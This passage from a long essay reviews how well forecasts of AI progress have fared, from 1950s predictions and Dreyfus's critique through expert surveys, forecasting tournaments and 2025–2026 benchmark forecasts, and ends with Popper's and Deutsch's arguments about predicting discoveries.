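|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | by 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon | 1960 and 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | by 1980–85 | Not by then |
| Good | 1962 | Machines tackle the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Not by then |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Not by then |
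| Minsky | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | within a generation | Not by then |
| Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | Machine with average human intelligence | 1973–78 | Not by then |
| Moravec | 1988 | Supercomputer matches the brain's power | before 2010 | Hardware on time, without human-level AI |

### Dreyfus and what computers would not do

Sceptics also made mistakes. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for RAND, was the most substantial early critique of AI. It divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that programmers could handle only two of them. It claimed that significant progress in the other two would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the only example was the brain.

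Dreyfus had pointed out that a ten-year-old beginner beat a chess program in 1960, and that in 1965 no program could beat an amateur. In 1967 he played the program Mac Hack and lost, as *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) recounts. His statement about 1965 may well have been true, but he had used the programs' weakness as evidence of a deep obstacle, and for amateur chess there was none. In 1967 he also doubted that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could move fast enough to play ping-pong. The computer scientist Seymour Papert ridiculed this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and robots were playing ping-pong by the late 1980s.

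Dreyfus predicted the next few decades better than the people he criticised. He saw that early success in AI research had repeatedly led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulty, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to fade in the same way. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong finds this especially impressive because Dreyfus had no background in AI. Muehlhauser expected to side with the critics of Dreyfus's report, but when he read it he found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

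Muehlhauser also explains why Dreyfus's critique looks worse than it was. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of his day, which relied on explicit rules and symbols. He was right that those methods would struggle with language and perception, but researchers made progress in both areas with programs that learn from examples, running on the same general kind of machine. A forecaster who finds a weakness in a method can predict that the method will stall, but needs a further argument to show that nobody will find another that works.

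### Armstrong and Sotala's database

Famous forecasts may be unrepresentative, so researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature for every prediction about AI since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each date to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. When forecasters had described partial AI or superintelligence instead, he used their dates unchanged.

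The forecast dates disagreed widely, often by fifty years. At most one of two forecasts that far apart can be close to right, which means many of the 95 must be badly wrong no matter when human-level AI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs about AI forecasters. The first, the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They compared predictions up to thirty years on either side of that date, and an even spread over those sixty years would have put about 17% in the ten-year window. The data therefore give little support to the law.

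The other belief is that AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this, since 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Forecasters have a motive for choosing such a date, because it is near enough to make present work seem important and far enough away that they may have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala found a similar pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed.

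That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because no machine had reached human level by 2012. Every prediction whose date had passed had therefore failed, whatever its reasoning, and predictions for later dates could not have failed yet.

### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of laypeople, which suggested that knowing about AI did not help people predict it. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

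Their public data had columns for how each person had reached a date, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority", but no column showing who was an expert. The "expert authority" label marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, whether the forecaster was that expert or was relying on one. It applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, exactly the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the paper.

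The two groups were therefore badly mixed. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article, counted as an expert. Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning on some occasions but not others.

Armstrong then compared the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on building general intelligence.

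| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ, though each is very small, and those most committed to building general AI gave the shortest timelines. The corrected data no longer support the claim that experts and laypeople predict alike. They also do not show that experts predict better, because in 2016 there was still no arrival date to compare the forecasts with. The wide disagreement, the result on lifetimes and the cluster around twenty years do not depend on the faulty column, so they still hold.

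The cluster around twenty years ahead has a different weakness, which is that many of the forecasts may not be independent. Muehlhauser sorted an edited version of the collection, with 65 individual forecasts, and found that 46 came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Forecasters who talk to each other tend to give similar dates. And if many forecasts were made in the same two years, a cluster twenty years ahead may only mean that the forecasters agreed on roughly 2030. Showing that forecasters always say twenty years would require many independent forecasts from every decade, and there are very few from the 1970s and 1980s.

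### Whether the field was always overoptimistic

People often summarise this history by saying that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines within a generation. The earliest survey of the field does not fit that summary. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". Muehlhauser gives the results:

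| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Nearly three-quarters of respondents expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years, and the largest group expected it after 2022. If the answers in the middle band were evenly spread, the median date was about 2014. That was too early, but decades later than the famous predictions by Simon, Good and Minsky. The survey did not measure respondents' confidence in their answers.

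Some researchers were cautious before 1972 as well. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, expected in 1963 that some kinds of programming would see "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years. But he thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which many parts together perform each function and no single part has a simple job. This is a fair description of the neural networks that later succeeded at both tasks, although they run as programs on conventional machines.

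At the same discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, the research director of Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who did not claim to be a computer expert, replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet on what machines would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much military thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider hoped for about 15 years in which people and computers would work as partners, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

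According to Muehlhauser, optimism peaked from 1956 to about 1973, after which most researchers learned from the failures and stopped naming dates. The search that produced Armstrong and Sotala's database found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were extrapolated from trends in computing power. Companies invested heavily in AI in the early 1980s, but mainly in "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. At a panel in 1984, AI researchers popularised the phrase "AI winter" to warn against raising expectations too high again.

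Muehlhauser also asked what a careful outsider could have concluded at the time. He thinks that if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. But Shannon and Pierce were well known and stated their views publicly, so a funder in the 1960s could have found a second opinion without much trouble.

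### How optimistic dates come to dominate the record

If most researchers were cautious or silent, the reputation for constant overoptimism must come partly from which forecasts people made, published and repeated. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes two ways this can happen.

People who think a problem can be solved soon are more likely to spend a career on it. Someone who thought in 1960 that human-level AI was two centuries away had good reason to study something else, and so would not be counted as an AI expert. The experts are therefore more optimistic than equally well-informed people outside the field. AI Impacts guesses that in groups selected for optimism, this could make the median date around two decades earlier. In Armstrong's comparison by occupation, AGI researchers gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers. This is consistent with selection, but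 the comparison can't rule out that the work itself made them optimistic.

Experts who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to publish their dates than those who expect it late, because a forecast of thinking machines in ten years is news and may help to raise money. Most early AI papers said nothing about timing. AI Impacts estimates that this publication bias makes published dates earlier by less than a decade. Both figures are rough estimates.

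Later writers choose again from the published forecasts. They have quoted the *Life* article for decades despite Minsky's denial, while few repeat Licklider's "10 or 500". The database's compilers were connected to the futurists who supplied many of its entries, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers with other contacts would have found a different set of forecasts.

Scoring forecasts before human-level AI exists adds another bias, because only forecasts that gave too early a date can be proved wrong by then. In 2012, a forecast of 1978 had clearly failed, but a forecast of 2200 could not yet be judged, even if it would turn out to be further off. This makes forecasters as a group look too optimistic, whatever their actual errors. Forecasts of narrower achievements can be checked for errors in both directions once those achievements happen, and AI researchers have reached many of them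 since 2012.

Surveys like Michie's avoid some of these biases because they also collect answers from people who would never have volunteered a date. The next expert survey on human-level AI that Muehlhauser knew of was in 2005, and large ones have been regular only since 2016. But even a perfect survey of AI researchers leaves out everyone who thought human-level AI was too distant to be worth working on.

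## AI forecasts since 2016 and their errors in both directions

Most of the dates AI researchers have given for human-level AI since 2016 come from surveys by AI Impacts, which invites everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that the added venues had no notable effect on opinion. In the journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues also found that most groups responded at similar rates.

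The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or machines that outdo people at every task, will be feasible. AI Impacts tells respondents to disregard whether anyone adopts it and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

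| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do all tasks | Even chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | after 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gave it as 2059, and AI Impacts later corrected the calculations. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In its headline for the 2024 results, AI Impacts described advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought".

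Researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 narrower achievements, such as writing a hit song. On average, the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. A one-year shift in the steps towards HLMI is hard to reconcile with a 13-year shift in HLMI itself. Researchers may have decided that fewer steps remained than they had thought, or their dates for distant events may depend only loosely on what they know about AI.

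### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,714 researchers about HLMI and 774 about the "full automation of labor", the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116.

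In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expected people to build AI that is better at everything and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Slow adoption should not explain the gap between the two groups' forecasts, because AI Impacts told both groups to consider only feasibility.

Grace and colleagues do not know what does explain it. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility, or thought more about physical work when they read "occupations". The assumption that science would continue undisrupted appeared only in the question about tasks. The people asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This could have pushed their dates later, because full automation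 has to wait for that job.

A smaller change of wording also moves the date. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which HLMI has a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight. The first version alone would have given a date of about 2040, and the second about 2057.

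The published date also leaves out the answers about occupations. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and lists whether to pool the two questions among the choices that affect the result most. Pooling them would give an even-odds date somewhere between 2047 and 2116.

Whichever version of the question they are asked, survey respondents give better than even odds that machines will be able to do everything by about 2116. But anyone planning a career or a pension system mostly needs to know whether to expect this closer to 2040 or 2116, and the answer depends on the wording of the question. Comparisons between surveys are safer when the wording stays the same, but even then the forecast date for full automation moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023.

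### The milestones that researchers forecast in 2016

Nobody can yet score the dates for HLMI, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrow tasks. Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts for these tasks six and a half years later. He used the forecasts for five and a half years ahead, rather than six and a half, because AI Impacts had counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within another year.

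Levermore estimates that the researchers expected AI to have achieved about nine of the 32 tasks, and he judged that it had achieved ten. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. When he made every predicted wait 1.5 times longer, the score rose to 0.27, and when he made every wait 1.5 times shorter, it rose to 0.29, so the researchers had judged the overall pace about right.

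The experts were less good at judging which tasks machines would master first. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that did happen, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts. That person would have needed to know the share in advance, and Levermore's method of rounding most of the probabilities down to 10% or 50% may have worsened the experts' score. Still, the experts' errors follow a pattern, with machines learning to write and program sooner than expected and taking longer than expected to master games and physical work.

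| Task | Expected wait in 2016 for an even chance | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 years | Yes |
| Win at the game *Angry Birds* | 4 years | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 5.5 years | No |
| Write good Python code | 10 years | Yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 10 years | Yes |
| Find and prove top theorems | 50 years | No |

Levermore admits that some of his verdicts are subjective, and puts the true number of completed tasks between 7 and 15.

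Forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also erred in both directions. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, with cash prizes and horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, Prieto checked where the true value fell within the range of values the forecasters had considered possible. If the forecasts were unbiased, the true values would be spread evenly across those ranges, with as many in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth.

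He found no evidence of bias across the 69 questions as a whole, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

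Some of the overestimates reveal little about AI. The questions on computing power used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends on when conferences fall. About 70% of the predictions beat a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. But the tournament's average score was well below the average for similar questions on Metaculus, so either AI was a harder subject or forecasters put less effort into these questions.

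### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts cover only a year or two, but they are numerous and give exact quantities. In one survey, 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts were close for most benchmarks, too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs.

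A larger set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had done better but still underestimated it.

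| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's group | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench score, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's group | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's group | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's group | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
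| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. The revenue figures multiply current sales up to a full year.)

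Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was higher than most on the panel, but lower than what Epoch AI's group had predicted for the end of 2025. The enthusiasts in that group were almost exactly right, though it helped that OpenAI announced a 24% score for its o3 model while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this score was already above the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement.

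Within Epoch AI's group, those who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the next year's test scores about as accurately as those who expected it sooner. The results therefore do not show that people with short AI timelines are better forecasters.

LEAP's forecasts of time horizons became outdated even faster. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon by how long the software tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panellists forecast the longest tasks that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a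 result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year and considered himself on track in October.

By then, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. They expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks at the same success rate in 2028, while the experts expected this in 2030. The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Superforecasters have a reputation for revising their forecasts quickly, so their low forecasts in 2025 are weak evidence about how accurate their next ones will be.

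Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old and new trends. He also expected test scores to rise by equal amounts. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a score that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to reach 8% next than 6%.

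His scorecard is a limited test of forecasters because most of its questions concern test scores and revenue, and the same acceleration affected nearly all of them. The errors are therefore closer to one large error than to several independent ones. Todd may also have erred once in the other direction, when he forecast revenue of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026.

### The forecasts about mathematics

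By far the largest recent error concerned unsolved problems in mathematics. The best known are the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by the end of 2024. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem of this kind by 2050. By the December 2024 survey, that date had moved to about 2054.

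In September 2026 OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

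Researchers had expected to wait about 30 years but waited only 21 months. Under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, the earliest acceptable date would have been 2045.

A researcher who expected a median wait of 30 years, and thought the solution equally likely to come in any year if it had not come already, would have given it about a 4% chance of arriving within 21 months. A single lucky breakthrough is an unlikely explanation for its early arrival, because AI solved two Millennium Prize problems within three months, along with many lesser ones.

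Other forecasters came closer but still expected progress to be too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. For a similar question about a highly complex mathematical problem, the median was 20% by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). That forecast has a poor Brier score of 0.64. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027, which scores 0.86. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

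The LEAP questions were also easier to satisfy than the AI Impacts one, because substantial help from AI was enough. This distinction matters for the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge guided the approach, but the 2054 date was still wrong because OpenAI's AI agents had found the Navier–Stokes proof two months earlier.

Todd had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions someone has already solved and having new ideas. Many AI researchers seem to have expected the same in mathematics. When AI Impacts asked respondents in 2023 to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they chose computing and mathematical jobs most often. In 2016, AI researchers had expected machines to fold laundry within 5.5 years but to need 50 years to prove top theorems. Early AI researchers had made a similar mistake about chess.

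### A scenario that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It describes AI taking over the work of programming and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, two of the group's members estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, a year of predicted progress would take about a year and a half. By July 2026 their preliminary estimate had risen to 75%.

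The average combines errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It also predicted that AI companies would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. But OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that the revenue gap was much wider by September 2026, when Anthropic earned about $65 billion and the scenario's prediction for the largest AI company was $38 billion.

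Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast, but they chose a strict method. Averaging all the individual predictions, instead of averaging by category, would have given a pace of 75%. The result for time horizons depends on which version of their forecast they use, because the graph they first published contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed and 104% as fast as their model implied.

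*AI 2027* describes the course of events its writers considered the single most likely, but their median dates were later, so even if their probabilities were right, events would probably unfold more slowly than in the scenario. Their dates have since moved both later and earlier. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them earlier again, forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

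### Dates that came too early

Some of the most widely reported forecasts of recent years promised too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
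- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five forecasts are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and the site deliberately collects the "loudest" ones, so its 20% success rate is not comparable to rates from broader samples. Still, a hospital that had stopped training radiologists on Hinton's advice would now be short of them, and driverless cars, which several companies had promised for around 2020, made only 0.27% of US ride-share trips at the end of 2024.

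Todd considers company leaders only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that something they promise within six months takes six to eighteen. A delay of up to a year is small for most purposes, but it can triple the wait, and the same proportional delay would turn a ten-year forecast into a thirty-year one. Nobody has shown that the rule holds over longer periods. It also fits forecasts of AI capabilities better than forecasts about whole professions, such as Hinton's.

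Vague wording again allows different verdicts on nearly the same claim. The *AI 2027* scenario had AI systems working "more like employees" in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this as fairly accurate, partly because Anthropic's programming agent was earning more than $500 million a year by that September, whereas the Ledger marked Altman's forecast about agents in the workforce as a miss. Programmers had started handing whole tasks to agents, but most other office workers had not.

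Forecasters have also overestimated how quickly AI would change public opinion. Epoch AI's group predicted that 2% of Americans would call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

The boldest economic forecasts cannot be checked yet. Some industry leaders expect unemployment of at least 10–20% by 2030, while the median LEAP expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2%, according to Wladawsky-Berger. Most forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd, who had agreed with them, finds that there have been none. They were right, but anyone who assumed that the economy would carry on much as before would have made the same forecast, so it is little evidence that they will foresee a large change.

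### Why test scores rose faster than the economy changed

AI beat forecasts in mathematics, programming and revenue without visibly changing national statistics, partly because it still assisted with only a small share of work. By Todd's figures, that share was 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. If AI raised output on those tasks by a quarter, total output would be about 1.4% higher. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which is hard to detect when growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

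AI companies' revenue is also small compared with the economy. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, about 0.3% of US GDP. Forecasters could therefore be wrong about revenue by a factor of two, as Epoch AI's group was for 2025, without having to change their GDP forecasts.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. Epoch AI describes the tasks in one test of AI research skills as very "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Developers can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Mathematics has the same advantage, since a proof is either valid or not. Some companies also have staff whose job is to raise particular benchmark scores. A manager replacing an employee with AI needs it to handle the unclear parts of the job too, and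 has to find someone to take responsibility when it fails.

Another reason is that forecasters have few good measurements of AI's effects outside the laboratory, whereas for benchmarks they can extend a published series of scores. Epoch AI suggests that this is partly why its group predicted those effects less accurately. More data would probably improve forecasts of revenue and hours of use. It would help less with unemployment, because AI is only one of many influences on it and forecasters would still have to guess what employers will do.

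The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, summed up the pattern by saying that models get more impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Revenue is an exception, because customers paid for AI sooner than even enthusiasts expected. This early revenue may be a sign of wider effects to come, or it may show that AI is already very valuable in a few occupations, such as programming, and much less so elsewhere.

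Rapid progress on benchmarks therefore does not settle the argument about AI timelines. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores show about AI's ability to do real work. Erdil could accept every high score in 2026 and still expect AGI to arrive late, while Lifland would take the same scores as evidence that it will arrive early.

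## Why discoveries are hard to date

The AI researchers who expected AI to take until the 2050s to solve a famous mathematics problem were trying to date a discovery. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some predictions about discoveries are impossible, however well informed the forecaster is. His argument rules out less than it seems to, but forecasts can also fail simply because the wait for a discovery varies enormously.

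### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking "historicism", his name for the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out its future course, as many Marxists thought. The blog naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper says there that the main arguments of the book, which he had developed by 1935, showed only that historicism was a poor method. He had since found what he considered a strictly logical refutation:

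1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. If a physicist could write down today a theory that physicists will discover in 2050, the discovery would have happened today. Popper thought that no predictor, including a computer, could work out its own future results in advance, because it would then already have them.

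As Mises Wire points out, Popper's argument is meant to refute any view that claims to predict the course of history, Marxist or not. But Popper says in the same preface that it rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may affect the outcome. Economists, for example, can still predict what will happen under given conditions. The argument mostly doesn't apply to a forecast of world population twenty years ahead, because most of the people counted are already alive.

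The argument also lets someone predict that a discovery will happen without saying what it will be. This is easiest when the problem is well posed, meaning people can say in advance what would count as solving it. Atomic power is a good example. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy warned that the energy in radioactive matter might be explosive. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that people might gain control of atomic energy soon or only after a century, but that "it will inevitably happen".

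In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) collected four decades of speculation about atomic energy, including remarks by 13 past or future Nobel laureates. They found no sign that anyone had suggested splitting heavy atoms in two, although measurements of atomic masses already implied that this would release energy. Vernadsky's broad forecast was right even though he knew nothing about the method.

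The time a discovery takes depends on what researchers have to find, which nobody knows yet. This makes its date hard to forecast, even though Popper's argument does not directly rule out such a forecast. A forecaster can still estimate the date from how long similar problems took to solve, if there are any.

### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, distinguishes prediction from prophecy. According to Times Higher Education's review of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, prediction is based rationally on present knowledge, while prophecy is based on an inability to imagine future knowledge. An astronomer who gives the date of an eclipse is predicting, but someone who gives the date of a cure for Alzheimer's disease is prophesying, even if they use graphs to support it.

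Deutsch extends Popper's argument to probabilities. In a passage that Zender quotes, Deutsch writes that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect it. If he is right, every AI timeline is prophecy, even one that gives a careful estimate, such as a 30% chance by a certain year, instead of a confident date.

The evidence on AI forecasts suggests a weaker claim than Deutsch's, that the order of discoveries is harder to predict than their overall pace. In 2016, AI researchers gave probabilities for when AI would achieve 32 tasks. Their forecasts were about right on the overall pace, even though nearly all the tasks achieved required new knowledge, but were little help in predicting which tasks would come first. Deutsch could answer that the researchers got the pace right by luck, and a single survey can't rule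 that out.

Zender also repeats the point that people in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power at all, rather than thinking it unlikely. This is barely true, because that same year the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton asked whether discs of radium would light bicycle lamps, and Soddy's warning came three years later.

### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, spoke about atomic energy to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He said that anyone who thought people could use it "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine".

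The statement was correct as worded, but newspapers dropped the qualification. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in the Otago Daily Times, carried a cable reporting that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Still, the usual retelling is partly fair to Rutherford, because his biographer A. S. Eve quotes him as also saying at the meeting that he believed scientists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent.

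Rutherford had a good reason for his doubts. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each hit released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. At a million electronvolts per proton, the machine would use roughly six million times as much energy as it released, a gap too large for any plausible improvement to close.

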